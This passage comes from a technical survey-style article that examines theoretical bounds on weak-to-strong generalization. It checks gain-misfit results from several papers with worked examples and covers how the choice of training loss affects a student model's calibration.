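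That explanation is doubtful, because the error term is far too large on the other datasets too, so it cannot explain why one of them behaves differently. For CIFAR-10 with 100 heads, it is at least 5 nats, more than twice the loss from guessing uniformly among 10 classes, yet CIFAR-10 followed the trend. In the synthetic tasks with 100 classes, 100 heads were enough for gain and misfit to agree. Incomplete training is at least as plausible an explanation, because fitting a mixture of 100 heads with 1,000 outputs each is a much larger non-convex problem than any of the others. Another is that the target lies further from anything the students could express. Repeating the comparison on ImageNet alone, with the best student's predictions for each $k$, would separate the effect of the unreachable target from the other explanations.

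Mulgund and Pabbaraju write in the lay summary on their ICML poster page that their extension brings the geometric ideas into line with practical use cases. Almost all the evidence for this comes from the plots rather than Theorem 4.3, and they acknowledge in the paper that their results look much tighter than the theorem suggests.

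## Bounds that need no convex class

The projection argument can be made to work with mixtures of heads, but only with an error term larger than any realistic gain. Two other approaches don't use projection. Yao and colleagues compare the test losses of any student and any teacher, regardless of how they were trained. Xu and colleagues average over the many teachers that could have trained a given student. Neither approach restricts the student's class, so both cover a single logistic head and a network whose weights are all trained. However, they don't show that the training procedure leads to an improvement.

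### How far apart two test losses can be

Suppose that the teacher, student and target all give every class a probability of at least $\gamma$. Lemma 1 of Yao and colleagues, from their paper comparing reverse and forward KL, bounds the difference in test loss in both directions:

$$\big|\mathrm{KL}(g\Vert s)-\mathrm{KL}(g\Vert w)\big|\le C_1\sqrt{\text{misfit}},\qquad C_1=\frac{\sqrt2}{\gamma}\log\frac1\gamma.$$

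The misfit can be either $\mathrm{KL}(w\Vert s)$ or $\mathrm{KL}(s\Vert w)$. Cross-entropy test losses obey the same bound. Their Theorem 1 limits only the gain, but with a smaller constant:

$$\mathrm{KL}(g\Vert w)-\mathrm{KL}(g\Vert s)\le C_2\sqrt{\text{misfit}},\qquad C_2=\frac{\sqrt2}{\gamma}.$$

The proof of Theorem 1 starts from Proposition 1, the identity behind the no-harm result for forward KL. By this identity, the gain equals $\mathbb{E}_x\sum_i g_i\log(s_i/w_i)$. Since $\log x\le x-1$, each logarithm is at most $(s_i-w_i)/w_i$, and therefore at most $|s_i-w_i|/\gamma$. The target's probabilities $g_i$ are at most 1, so dropping them can only raise the sum. Pinsker's inequality then bounds the sum of the absolute differences by $\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$. That sum is symmetric in the two models, so the bound holds for either direction of KL.

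Yao and colleagues base their proof of Lemma 1 on a formula of Donsker and Varadhan, which limits how much the average of a bounded function can change when classes are drawn from one distribution instead of another. If the function stays between $-M$ and $M$, the change is at most $M\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$. They choose the function $\frac{g_i}{p_i}\log\frac{g_i}{p_i}$, whose average under a model $p$ is $\mathrm{KL}(g\Vert p)$. The proof has a gap because the formula compares averages of a single function, but this function contains $p$ and so differs between the teacher and the student. The lemma is still true for $\gamma$ below $1/e$, about 0.37. Exchanging student and teacher in the proof of Theorem 1 shows that the harm, like the gain, is at most $C_2\sqrt{\text{misfit}}$, and $C_2$ is smaller than $C_1$ for these $\gamma$.

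### Does a close fit limit the gain?

Yao and colleagues use these bounds to warn that a student that reaches its training objective cannot improve much on its teacher, because weak-to-strong training minimizes the misfit and the gain is at most a constant times the misfit's square root. This is true when the misfit is zero, since the two models are then identical. At any other misfit it depends on the constant. The constants are large in their experiments, with $C_2$ about 1,414 and $C_1$ about 9,769, because $\gamma$ is $10^{-3}$.

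The reverse-trained student in the earlier two-input example, whose teacher was undecided on input A, had a misfit of 0.064 and a gain of 0.063. Here is what the bounds allow at that misfit, in nats:

| Smallest probability $\gamma$ | Largest possible difference in loss | Lemma 1 | Theorem 1 | $\sqrt{2\,\text{misfit}/\gamma}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.20 | 8.24 | 3.58 | 1.13 |
| 0.001 | 6.91 | 2,471 | 358 | 11.3 |

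The second column is $\log\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}$, an upper bound on the difference between any two test losses, whatever the misfit. Both published bounds are larger than this in both rows, so neither is informative. With $\gamma=10^{-3}$, Lemma 1 becomes informative only when the misfit is below about $5\times10^{-7}$.

The last column comes from the sharper logarithm inequality that Mulgund and Pabbaraju conjectured, which we proved in the previous section. Applying it to the identity in Proposition 1 replaces $1/\gamma$ with $1/\sqrt\gamma$ and bounds both gain and harm. The resulting bound excludes some outcomes for $\gamma=0.1$ but still excludes none for $\gamma=10^{-3}$.

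A better constant would not make the warning correct either, because a large gain is possible at this misfit. Take a single input where the teacher gives the right answer a probability of 0.001 and the target gives it 0.999. A student that gives it 0.027 has a misfit $\mathrm{KL}(s\Vert w)$ of 0.064, and its test loss is 3.59 instead of the teacher's 6.89. The student is still wrong but less confident, which greatly reduces log loss. So a student can fit its teacher closely and still gain several nats if the teacher was confidently wrong.

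Yao and colleagues also give a corollary without the square root. If the student is at least as good as its teacher and $\mathrm{KL}(w\Vert s)$ is at least $2/\gamma$, then the gain is at most $\mathrm{KL}(w\Vert s)$. No pair of models meets the second condition, because when every probability is at least $\gamma$, the divergence cannot exceed $\log(1/\gamma)$, which is always less than $2/\gamma$ (6.9 against 2,000 in their experiments). Without that condition, the bound can fail. The constant student that forward KL training produced from a teacher predicting 0.9 and 0.6 had a gain of 0.081 when the target was 0.7, but its forward misfit was only 0.063.

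### A condition on each prediction

Yao and colleagues also use Proposition 1 to find a condition under which the student must improve. The condition is that, on every input and for every class, the student's probability lies between the teacher's and the target's, so either $g_i\ge s_i\ge w_i$ or $g_i\le s_i\le w_i$.

The condition works because of the three-point identity, whose cross term for KL is $\mathbb{E}_x\sum_i(g_i-s_i)\log(s_i/w_i)$. If the student lies between teacher and target, then $g_i-s_i$ and $\log(s_i/w_i)$ never have opposite signs, so the cross term is not negative. The gain is then at least the reverse misfit, which is more than Yao and colleagues claimed for the condition, and this requires neither a convex class nor a particular training loss. Their reason was that each term $g_i\log(s_i/w_i)$ should be positive, but that cannot happen for all classes at once, because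 a student that raises one probability has to lower another, which makes that term negative.

The condition is much stronger than necessary. In the worked example with a constant target of 0.7, the reverse-trained student predicted 0.786 on an input where the teacher predicted 0.6, overshooting the target, yet the average gain still equaled the misfit. The condition also can't be checked without knowing the target. Yao and colleagues argue that reverse KL makes the condition easier to meet because it concentrates on answers to which the teacher assigns high probability, but they don't prove this.

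### Averaging over possible teachers

In *On the Emergence of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, an earlier version of the bias-variance paper that ICML published in 2026, Xu, Yao and colleagues (2025) treat the teacher as random. A different training sample or random seed would have produced a different teacher, which would have trained a different student, so teacher and student have a joint distribution. Given one trained student, some teachers are more likely than others to have supplied its labels. Xu and colleagues call the distribution over these teachers the posterior of the teacher. The posterior-mean teacher is their average prediction on each input, weighted by that distribution.

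With a Bregman divergence there are two ways to average. The ordinary expectation averages the predictions. The dual expectation, written $\mathcal{E}$, averages the slopes of the generator and converts the result back:

$$\nabla\psi\big(\mathcal{E}[w]\big)=\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\psi(w)\big].$$

For squared error, the dual expectation equals the ordinary mean. For KL, it averages log-probabilities, exponentiates them, and rescales the results to sum to one, which for two classes means averaging log-odds. If the possible teachers predict 0.9 and 0.6 with equal probability, the ordinary mean is 0.75 and the dual mean is 0.786. These match the constant student's predictions under forward and reverse KL training, respectively.

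Theorem 4.1 of the ICML version follows from the three-point identity for target, student and teacher. Take its average over all teacher-student pairs, with $\mathbb{E}$ now covering the pairs as well as the inputs. Once the student is given, $g-s$ and $\nabla\psi(s)$ don't vary with the teacher, so averaging over the teachers changes only $\nabla\psi(w)$:

$$\mathbb{E}[D(g,w)]=\mathbb{E}[D(g,s)]+\mathbb{E}[D(s,w)]+\mathbb{E}\big\langle g-s,\;\nabla\psi(s)-\mathbb{E}[\nabla\psi(w)\mid s]\big\rangle.$$

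By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the size of an average inner product is at most the product of the two root-mean-square lengths. So the last term cannot be lower than minus that product, which gives

$$\mathbb{E}[D(g,s)]\le\mathbb{E}[D(g,w)]-\mathbb{E}[D(s,w)]+\epsilon_1,$$

$$\epsilon_1=\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\Vert g-s\Vert^2}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big\Vert\nabla\psi(s)-\mathbb{E}[\nabla\psi(w)\mid s]\big\Vert^2}.$$

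The same steps with the order of the arguments reversed give the other half of the theorem:

$$\mathbb{E}[D(s,g)]\le\mathbb{E}[D(w,g)]-\mathbb{E}[D(w,s)]+\epsilon_2,$$

$$\epsilon_2=\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\Vert\nabla\psi(g)-\nabla\psi(s)\Vert^2}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big\Vert s-\mathbb{E}[w\mid s]\big\Vert^2}.$$

For KL, the first inequality pairs test loss with reverse misfit and the second pairs reverse risk with forward misfit, as in the projection results. The second inequality again gives no information if the target is 0 or 1. Xu and colleagues use a longer derivation with two bias-variance decompositions, in which the teacher's variance appears twice and cancels.

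The theorem holds for any student class, whether or not the student can reach the target. It also holds when the student did not learn from the teacher, because the identity is true for any models. An appendix gives a version for a teacher and student drawn independently of each other. Any effect of training has to enter through the residuals $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_2$.

Corollary 4.1 gives conditions under which $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_2$ vanish. If the student equals the dual posterior-mean teacher on every input, $\epsilon_1$ is zero and the inequality becomes an equality. The gain is then the variance of the possible teachers, meaning their average divergence from their dual mean. If the student instead equals the ordinary posterior mean on every input, $\epsilon_2$ is zero and the inequality for reverse risk becomes an equality. A student generally can't match both means because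 they differ, as 0.75 and 0.786 do in the earlier example.

The mechanism is averaging out noise. A student that predicts the mean of its possible teachers loses the part of the error that varies from teacher to teacher and keeps the part they all share. In their lay summary on the ICML page, Xu and colleagues conclude that the student should learn the signal common to the weak supervision and not imitate one teacher.

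### The bound under squared loss

Squared loss shows most clearly how much the theorem can deliver. Let $e$ be the square root of the student's test loss, $m$ the misfit, and $r$ the mean squared distance between the student and the posterior-mean teacher. The slope of the generator is $2x$, which adds a factor of 2, so the theorem becomes

$$\text{gain}\ge m-2e\sqrt r.$$

Xu and colleagues show that $r=m-v$, where $v$ is the variance that the teacher still has once the student is known, so $r$ is at most $m$. In the worst case, $r=m$, the right side is positive only if the student's root error $e$ is less than half its root distance from the teacher, $\sqrt m$.

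That case requires no theory of training. If the student is within $e$ of the target and $\sqrt m$ away from the teacher, the triangle inequality puts the teacher at least $\sqrt m-e$ from the target. When $e$ is less than half of $\sqrt m$, the teacher is therefore farther from the target than the student is. The difference of the squares, $(\sqrt m-e)^2-e^2=m-2e\sqrt m$, is the theorem's bound.

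The worst case arises when the student's weights reveal which teacher trained it. The posterior then contains only that teacher, so $v$ is zero and the residual is as large as it can be for the given misfit. In the squared-loss toy example, where the target is 2 and a single teacher predicts 3 and 5, the student that predicts 4 gains 1, but the bound is $1-4=-3$. The capped student, which predicts 3, gains 4, but the bound is $2-2\sqrt2\approx-0.83$. Charikar and colleagues' theorem guarantees gains of 1 and 2, respectively, because it uses convexity to determine the sign of the cross term, which the Cauchy–Schwarz bound ignores.

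KL behaves similarly. For the reverse-trained constant student with a target of 0.7, gain and misfit are both 0.067, but the residual, computed from one probability and its log-odds, is 0.077. The bound therefore does not rule out a student slightly worse than its teacher.

Another awkward feature is that the student's error $e$ stands on both sides of the inequality. For squared loss one can solve for it. With $t$ for the teacher's root error, the result is

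$$e\le\sqrt r+\sqrt{t^2-v}.$$

The second root is the root error of the posterior-mean teacher, because averaging removes the variance $v$ from the teacher's loss. The student's root error is therefore at most its distance from the posterior-mean teacher plus that teacher's own root error. The theorem needs $v$ to be large because, if the posterior has collapsed to one teacher, the theorem compares the student only with that teacher.

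When a large student has nearly memorized thousands of soft labels, it seems likely that few other teachers could have produced the same weights, so the posterior over teachers given those weights would probably be close to collapsed. But the derivation doesn't need to condition on the weights. At an input $x$, the cross term depends on the student only through its prediction at $x$, so one can condition on that prediction alone. The residual then measures whether, over all the teacher-student pairs in which the student predicts, say, 0.8 at $x$, the teachers' log-odds average to the log-odds of 0.8. This condition is weaker than the published one, so its residual is never larger, and it can hold even when a student's weights identify its teacher. It doesn't help if there is only one possible teacher, as in the toy example.

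### The ridge-regression example

Xu and colleagues analyze a solvable case in which the student does approach its posterior-mean teacher. Inputs have $d_w$ independent Gaussian coordinates, each with variance $1/d_w$. The teacher is linear, $w(x)=x\cdot\theta$, and its weights $\theta$ are random with mean $\mu$ and variance $B$ in each coordinate. The student has a fixed random layer with $d_s$ units, followed by a linear head trained by ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large weights) on $n$ inputs labeled by the teacher.

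In Theorem 5.1, all three sizes grow, but the student's grows faster than the teacher's, so that $d_s/d_w\to\infty$. The labeled inputs stay fewer than the input dimensions, with $n/d_w\to\gamma_2<1$. (This $\gamma_2$ is unrelated to the smallest probability $\gamma$.) The misfit then tends to $B(1-\gamma_2)$ and the residual to zero, so the expected gain also tends to $B(1-\gamma_2)$.

The student recovers the teacher's weights almost exactly in the $n$ directions that the training inputs span, and its weights are essentially zero in the remaining directions. The labels contain no information about the teacher's weights in those remaining directions, so the posterior does not collapse there, and the best guess for these weights is the mean $\mu$.

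The theorem makes the strong assumption that $\Vert\mu\Vert^2$ stays below a fixed constant as the dimension grows. A teacher's prediction is the sum of $x\cdot\mu$, which all the teachers share, and $x\cdot(\theta-\mu)$, which is specific to each teacher. The shared part has variance $\Vert\mu\Vert^2/d_w$, which tends to zero, while the specific part has variance $B$. So in the limit the teachers' predictions are entirely noise. If the target is the mean teacher, $g(x)=x\cdot\mu$, then a model that always predicts zero has a loss that tends to zero and beats both teacher and student.

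Suppose instead that the shared part keeps a variance of $A$, and that the target is still the mean teacher. The misfit formula in Xu and colleagues' proof contains the factor $B+\Vert\mu\Vert^2/d_w$, so the misfit tends to $(A+B)(1-\gamma_2)$. The teacher's loss is $B$. The student inherits the noise in the directions it has learned and misses the signal in the others, so its loss is $\gamma_2B+(1-\gamma_2)A$ and its gain is $(B-A)(1-\gamma_2)$. For $B=1$ and $\gamma_2=0.6$:

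| Signal variance $A$ | Teacher's loss | Student's loss | Misfit | Gain | Loss of always predicting zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.4 | 1.2 | −0.4 | 2 |

The student's loss is a weighted average of the teacher's loss and the loss of always predicting zero, so the student can beat the teacher only when the teacher is worse than that baseline. Misfit does not predict the gain here, because misfit rises with the signal while the gain falls. The residual also does not vanish when there is a signal. The example does show that a large student can match its posterior-mean teacher, but only for a student that shrinks its predictions on unseen inputs toward zero, in a setting where zero is nearly correct.

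The non-convexity that the general theorem allows plays no role in the example either, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge. The student's class is convex and contains both the teacher and the target. The gain comes from the shortage of labels, since a student trained on the whole input distribution would copy the teacher and gain nothing. Xu and colleagues criticize the older theorems for assuming realizability and not explaining why a student should be large. In their example, the misfit falls as the student grows, apart from an error that vanishes in the limit, so a larger student is closer to the posterior mean but has less misfit to turn into gain. The introduction to the 2025 version described a misfit that vanished as the student grew, which would eliminate the gain. In the ICML version, the misfit has a nonzero limit, and Xu and colleagues state that enlarging the student need not maximize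 the improvement.

They conjecture that the same convergence holds for KL but have no proof. The squared-loss argument depends on exact results about how error changes with model size, and nobody has comparable results for cross-entropy.

### Teacher ensembles and student size

The experiments used language models with all weights trainable. GPT-2 supervised GPT-2 Medium, Large and XL, and Qwen-1.8B supervised Qwen-7B and Qwen-14B, on product reviews from Amazon Polarity and on a Twitter sentiment dataset. Since the posterior-mean teacher is unavailable, Xu and colleagues approximated it with an ensemble. They fine-tuned copies of the same pretrained teacher on separate subsets of the data and trained the student on the dual expectation of their predictions.

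To separate bias from variance, they drew five disjoint sets of 10,000 Amazon reviews, used half of each for the teacher and half for the student, and repeated the training with four random seeds. For Twitter they used three sets of 14,000 and five seeds. The average model's prediction on a test input is the normalized geometric mean of the trained models' probabilities. Bias is the KL divergence from the true label to this average model, and variance is the mean KL divergence from the average model to the individual ones. Their sum is the expected test loss.

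Students that learned from an ensemble consistently had a lower test loss than students of single teachers, and most of the improvement was in the variance. Xu and colleagues present this as a check of their theory. The result is consistent with the theory, but it was likely anyway. By the same decomposition, an ensemble that averages log-probabilities has a lower loss than its members do on average, so these students had a better teacher. The ensemble also averages over all teachers, whereas the theorem requires an average over only those compatible with a particular student. A more direct test would estimate the residual, or at least compare the gain with the misfit as Mulgund and Pabbaraju did.

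Larger students were closer to the students of the ensembles, which fits the idea that a student gets closer to its posterior-mean teacher as its size increases. However, the test loss did not fall steadily with size. Qwen-7B did better than Qwen-14B, and Xu and colleagues suggest that the larger model may have reduced the misfit too aggressively.

The bias estimates are harder to reconcile with the theory. Bias was much larger than variance in these students, and increasing the student's size mainly lowered the bias. But in the ideal case of Corollary 4.1, the gain equals the teachers' variance conditional on the student, which cannot exceed their total variance. If variance is also a small part of the teachers' loss, averaging it away can explain only a small gain. A student that improves by more than that is correcting mistakes its possible teachers share, and a better pretrained representation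 is the more natural explanation.

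## What the training loss does to the student's confidence and calibration

A gain in test loss means that the student's probabilities are better on average than the teacher's, but they may still be poorly calibrated. A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that answers it gives a probability of 0.8 are correct 80% of the time. Calibration is especially important to a supervisor who cannot check the student's answers, since confidence may be the only sign of which answers to trust.

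### Calibration error and its estimate

With two classes and a student that gives the first class probability $s(x)$, the expected calibration error (ECE) is

$$\mathrm{ECE}(s)=\mathbb{E}_x\big|\,s(x)-c(x)\,\big|,\qquad c(x)=\Pr\big(\text{first class}\mid s(x)\big).$$

Here $c(x)$ is how often the first class is correct among all inputs that receive the same prediction as $x$. Yao and colleagues' paper on the capabilities and limitations of weak-to-strong generalization uses the marginal calibration error (MCE), which sums the same quantity over all classes. With two classes the two terms are equal, so MCE is twice ECE.

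A model rarely gives exactly the same probability twice, so accuracy cannot be measured separately for each value. The usual estimate of expected calibration error (ECE) sorts predictions into bins, such as ten ranges of confidence, and compares the average confidence in each bin with the proportion of correct answers. It then averages the absolute gaps, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin. The estimate can be too low if a bin contains both overconfident and underconfident predictions, because their errors cancel. Chance pushes the estimate up, because the proportion correct in a finite sample usually differs from the true frequency. With 4,000 test examples spread evenly over ten bins, a perfectly calibrated model would show an ECE of about 0.02 if its predictions were near 0.5, and about 0.012 if they were near 0.9.

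### What a lower test loss leaves open

Calibration alone does not make a model useful. If half of all answers are "yes", a model that always predicts 0.5 is perfectly calibrated and tells nobody anything. Test loss penalizes both faults, and the three-point identity separates them. Put $c$ between the target and the student:

$$\mathrm{KL}(g\Vert s)=\mathrm{KL}(g\Vert c)+\mathrm{KL}(c\Vert s).$$

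The cross term is zero because $c$ is the average of $g$ over inputs with the same prediction, and the other factor, the difference in log-odds between $c$ and $s$, is constant over those inputs. The first term is the loss from giving the same prediction to inputs with different targets, and the second is the loss from miscalibration. Cross-entropy adds the target's entropy, which does not depend on the student.

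A student can therefore gain a lot by distinguishing between inputs while becoming less calibrated, even when every condition of the reverse KL theorem holds. Suppose there are two equally likely inputs, the target is 0.9 on the first and 0.1 on the second, and the teacher predicts 0.5 on both. The student may predict any $p$ from 0.8 to 0.99 on the first input and $1-p$ on the second. This class is convex and contains the target. Reverse KL training chooses 0.8 and 0.2, which reduces the test loss from 0.368 to 0.037. The gain of 0.331 exceeds the misfit of 0.193, as the theorem requires, but the calibration error rises from zero for the teacher to 0.1 for the student.

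ECE can rise even if the whole gain comes from the calibration term. In the constant-student example, the teacher predicts 0.9 and 0.6. If the target is 0.5 on both inputs, the entire test loss is miscalibration because the target does not vary. Training with reverse KL gives a student prediction of 0.786 and lowers the loss from the teacher's 0.266 to 0.198. ECE rises from 0.25 to 0.286 because it weights every unit of error equally, while KL penalizes the teacher's 0.9 much more than its 0.6.

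### The prediction each loss favours

The four training losses differ most clearly on a single input. Suppose that the teacher gives the first class a probability of 0.55 and the student is free to predict anything:

| Training loss | Value at $s=0.55$ | At $s=0.8$ | As $s\to1$ | Favoured prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL, $\mathrm{KL}(w\Vert s)$ | 0 | 0.159 | infinite | 0.55 |
| Forward cross-entropy, $\mathrm{CE}(w,s)$ | 0.688 | 0.847 | infinite | 0.55 |
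| Reverse KL, $\mathrm{KL}(s\Vert w)$ | 0 | 0.138 | 0.598 | 0.55 |
| Reverse cross-entropy, $\mathrm{CE}(s,w)$ | 0.688 | 0.638 | 0.598 | 1 |

The first three losses favour copying the teacher. Reverse cross-entropy favours certainty, and it would do so for a teacher at 0.51 as well. With $z_w$ for the teacher's log-odds and $q$ for the probability that the student gives to the answer the teacher finds less likely,

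$$\mathrm{CE}(s,w)=\mathbb{E}_x\big[-\log\max(w,1-w)\big]+\mathbb{E}_x\big[\,|z_w|\,q\,\big].$$

The student affects only the second term, which is a weighted count of its disagreements with the teacher's yes-or-no answers. Inputs on which the teacher is unsure get little weight, but the student does not lower its loss by being unsure on them too.

For a logistic head, this means the training loss may have no minimum. If some head agrees with the teacher's yes-or-no answer on every input, scaling up its weights always lowers the loss. The student's final confidence then depends on when training stops or on a penalty for large weights, and is a poor indicator of how often the student is right.

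A student that has become completely certain has a calibration error equal to its error rate, so how bad certainty is depends on the task. Xu and colleagues trained GPT-2 Medium with reverse cross-entropy on labels from GPT-2, using two datasets of paired chatbot replies in which a label marks the preferred one. The student's accuracy was 93.0% on CAI-Harmless, which is about harmlessness, and 66.4% on HH-RLHF, which is mostly about helpfulness. If it had been completely certain, its calibration error would have been 0.07 on CAI-Harmless and 0.34 on HH-RLHF. On CAI-Harmless, a completely certain student might even be better calibrated than an underconfident teacher.

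This preference for certainty is why the bound that Yao and colleagues extended from reverse KL to reverse cross-entropy failed in the earlier example with a teacher at 0.6. They also state a second form of the bound, which guarantees a gain at least as large as the misfit if $\mathrm{CE}(g,s)-\log k$ is nonnegative, where $k$ is the number of classes. They expect this condition to hold, but it requires the student to do no better than a uniform guess, whose loss is $\log k$.

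### Average confidence inherited from the teacher

A logistic head usually has an intercept, a trainable number $b$ that it adds to its score for every input. The derivative of the forward objective with respect to $b$ is the average of $s-w$. At the minimum this is zero, so

$$\mathbb{E}_x[s]=\mathbb{E}_x[w].$$

If the intercept is trainable and training reaches a point where the derivative is zero, the student's average probability equals the teacher's, exactly on the training inputs and up to sampling error on new ones. This holds even with a penalty on the other weights, and also when all of a network's weights are trained.

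A calibrated model's average probability must equal the overall frequency of the first class, $\mathbb{E}_x[g]$. Since the average of absolute errors is at least the absolute value of the average error,

$$\mathrm{ECE}(s)\ge\big|\,\mathbb{E}_x[w]-\mathbb{E}_x[g]\,\big|.$$

If the teacher gives "yes" an average probability of 0.8 and "yes" is right 70% of the time, a student trained with forward KL has a calibration error of at least 0.1, however capable it is.

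The intercept alone does not transmit overconfidence that is balanced between the classes. A teacher may predict 0.95 on half of the inputs and 0.05 on the other half when the true frequencies are 0.8 and 0.2, and its average of 0.5 is still correct. The other weights carry over this kind of error. Each of them gives an equation like the one for the intercept, and together the equations imply

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[(s-w)\,z_s\big]=0,$$

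where $z_s$ is the student's log-odds. If the student's representation is a single number that distinguishes the two halves, it learns to predict 0.95 and 0.05 as well.

With reverse KL, the condition for the intercept is instead

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[s(1-s)(z_s-z_w)\big]=0.$$

Under reverse training, the student matches a weighted average of the teacher's log-odds, with the most weight on inputs where the student is undecided. For a constant student the weights are equal, so a few very confident labels can have a large effect. If the teacher predicts 0.5 on three inputs and 0.999 on a fourth, a constant student predicts 0.625 after forward training and 0.849 after reverse training. If the teacher's predictions are all above 0.5, the reverse-trained constant student is at least as confident as the forward-trained one, because the logistic function flattens toward 1.

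The difference can help or hurt. Here are the calibration errors for the teacher that predicts 0.9 and 0.6, whose constant student predicts 0.75 or 0.786:

| True frequencies | Teacher | Forward KL student | Reverse KL student |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.036 |
| 0.7 and 0.7 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.086 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.286 |
| 0.95 and 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.164 |

In the first row, the teacher is perfectly calibrated, but the student trained with reverse KL is not. In the last row, the teacher is underconfident on average, and the student's extra confidence from reverse KL training brings it closer to the truth.

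### Does lower entropy help the student?

Xu and colleagues draw a practical lesson about confidence from their bound. Their Corollary 6.1 rewrites the general inequality for KL in terms of cross-entropy:

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{CE}(g,s)]\le\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{CE}(g,w)]-\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{CE}(s,w)]+\mathbb{E}[H(s)]+\epsilon_1.$$

The student's entropy $H(s)$ is added on the right-hand side, so lower entropy tightens the upper bound on the student's loss. They conclude that confident predictions help a student outperform its teacher, and cite the confidence term that Burns and colleagues added to the training loss as a similar method.

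The entropy term comes from writing the misfit in terms of cross-entropy. The original inequality contains $-\mathrm{KL}(s\Vert w)$, which equals $-\mathrm{CE}(s,w)+H(s)$. Changing the student's entropy requires changing its predictions, which also changes $\mathrm{CE}(s,w)$ and the residual $\epsilon_1$.

Suppose that the teacher and the target are both 0.55, and the student moves from 0.55 to 0.8. Its entropy falls by 0.188 and the reverse cross-entropy by 0.050, so the first three terms of the bound fall by 0.138, which is the new reverse misfit. But the residual rises from zero to 0.296, so lowering the entropy has raised the student's actual test loss from 0.688 to 0.847. Moving the student to 0.5 instead would raise its entropy and also increase the misfit.

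The second inequality in Corollary 6.1 measures the test loss by reverse cross-entropy, $\mathrm{CE}(s,g)$. There the entropy term comes from the measure of test loss, because $\mathrm{CE}(s,g)=\mathrm{KL}(s\Vert g)+H(s)$. A student can therefore score better by being certain, even when the target is not. If the target gives the first class probability 0.55, a student that matches it scores 0.688, and a student that is certain of the first class scores 0.598, which is better. Xu and colleagues show in their Proposition 1 that under ideal conditions, with the student equal to the average of its possible teachers, the gain on this measure is strictly smaller than the gain in reverse risk. The gain is in fact exactly zero, because reverse cross-entropy is linear in the prediction, so the average of several predictions scores the same as they do on average.

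A causal version of the claim would be about sharpening, which multiplies all of the student's log-odds by a factor slightly above 1. Sharpening lowers entropy and leaves accuracy unchanged. The test loss changes at a rate of $\mathbb{E}_x[(s-g)z_s]$, which is negative if the student is underconfident and positive if it is overconfident. For a logistic head after forward training, the optimality condition for the weights lets us replace $s$ by $w$, so the rate is $\mathbb{E}_x[(w-g)z_s]$. Sharpening therefore helps if the teacher was underconfident in the directions that the student uses, and the bound does not establish whether it was.

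### Calibration bounds and measurements

In Theorem 2 of their paper on capabilities and limitations, Yao and colleagues try to limit how far the student's calibration can drift from the teacher's:

$$\big|\mathrm{MCE}(s)-\mathrm{MCE}(w)\big|\le2\sqrt{1-\exp\big(-\mathrm{KL}(w\Vert s)\big)}.$$

They infer that a good student needs a well-calibrated teacher, since a student that imitates its teacher closely inherits the teacher's calibration error.

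The theorem fails as stated. Suppose the answer is "yes" for half of the inputs and "no" for the other half, and the teacher always gives "yes" a probability of 0.5, so its calibration error is zero. The student gives "yes" a probability of 0.51 when the answer is "yes" and 0.49 when it is "no". The forward misfit is only 0.0002, so by the theorem the student's MCE should be at most 0.03. But the answer is always "yes" when the student predicts 0.51, and its MCE is 0.98. The small change in predictions has split one group of inputs, in which "yes" had a frequency of 0.5, into two groups in which its frequencies are 1 and 0. The student is always right, so its calibration error is entirely underconfidence, which sharpening would remove.

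The bound does hold if the student's prediction is a one-to-one function of the teacher's. Both models then sort the inputs into the same groups with the same frequencies, so their calibration errors can differ by no more than their predictions do. Even then the bound is loose. It allows ECE to change by 0.25 in either direction at a misfit of 0.063, the value for the forward-trained constant student.

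That is several times the errors that Yao and colleagues measured. They trained GPT-2 and Pythia models of different sizes on CAI-Harmless, with 4,000 examples each for the teacher, the student and testing. Larger students tended to have a higher ECE. With the student fixed, its ECE first fell and then rose as the teacher got larger. They read this as a trade-off between the teacher's calibration error and its disagreement with the student. The trade-off is possible, but an upper bound on the sum of two terms does not predict a U-shaped curve.

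Their second experiment is more informative. They used the smallest model of each family as the teacher and trained the students for more and more epochs (passes through the data). The teachers' results, after training on correct labels, were:

| Teacher | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 92.45% | 0.049 |
| GPT-2 Base | 90.95% | 0.042 |

With longer training, the students' accuracy and ECE both fell toward the teacher's values, so their calibration improved as their accuracy declined. GPT-2 XL ended up less accurate than its teacher. The overall trend is expected when students closely imitate a teacher that is less accurate but better calibrated, as Pythia-70M was within its family. With a badly calibrated teacher, longer training would presumably make calibration worse. Small differences between these ECE values mean little, because chance alone can produce an ECE of 0.01 to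 0.02 with 4,000 test examples.

The condition on the intercept does not apply to these models. They score the two replies separately and subtract one score from the other, so any constant cancels. The equations for the other weights still apply if training reaches a minimum.

All of these students learned with forward KL. Yao and colleagues compare all four losses in their other paper, but only by accuracy, and Xu and colleagues also use accuracy in their main comparison of losses. These experiments do not show which direction of KL gives better calibration. If the trained students still exist, comparing their calibration would require only their predicted probabilities on a labeled test set.

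### Correcting one model with another

If the teacher is better calibrated than the student, one can use it to correct the student's confidence after training. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for doing this without correct labels. It pairs a strong but miscalibrated model, called the primary, with a weaker model that is assumed to be calibrated, called the reference. The method keeps both models frozen and uses only their predictions on the same unlabeled inputs to produce a function that improves each of the primary's predictions.

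The method depends on whether the two models contradict each other. Kong and colleagues call two models mutually calibrated if some assignment of outcomes would make both of them calibrated. In their example, the primary predicts 0.1 for one half of a set of investments and 0.7 for the other half, while the reference predicts 0.5 for all of them. The primary is calibrated only if 40% of the investments succeed and the reference only if 50% do, so they cannot both be calibrated. Someone who offered suitable bets to both forecasters could make a guaranteed average profit of almost 0.1 per investment.

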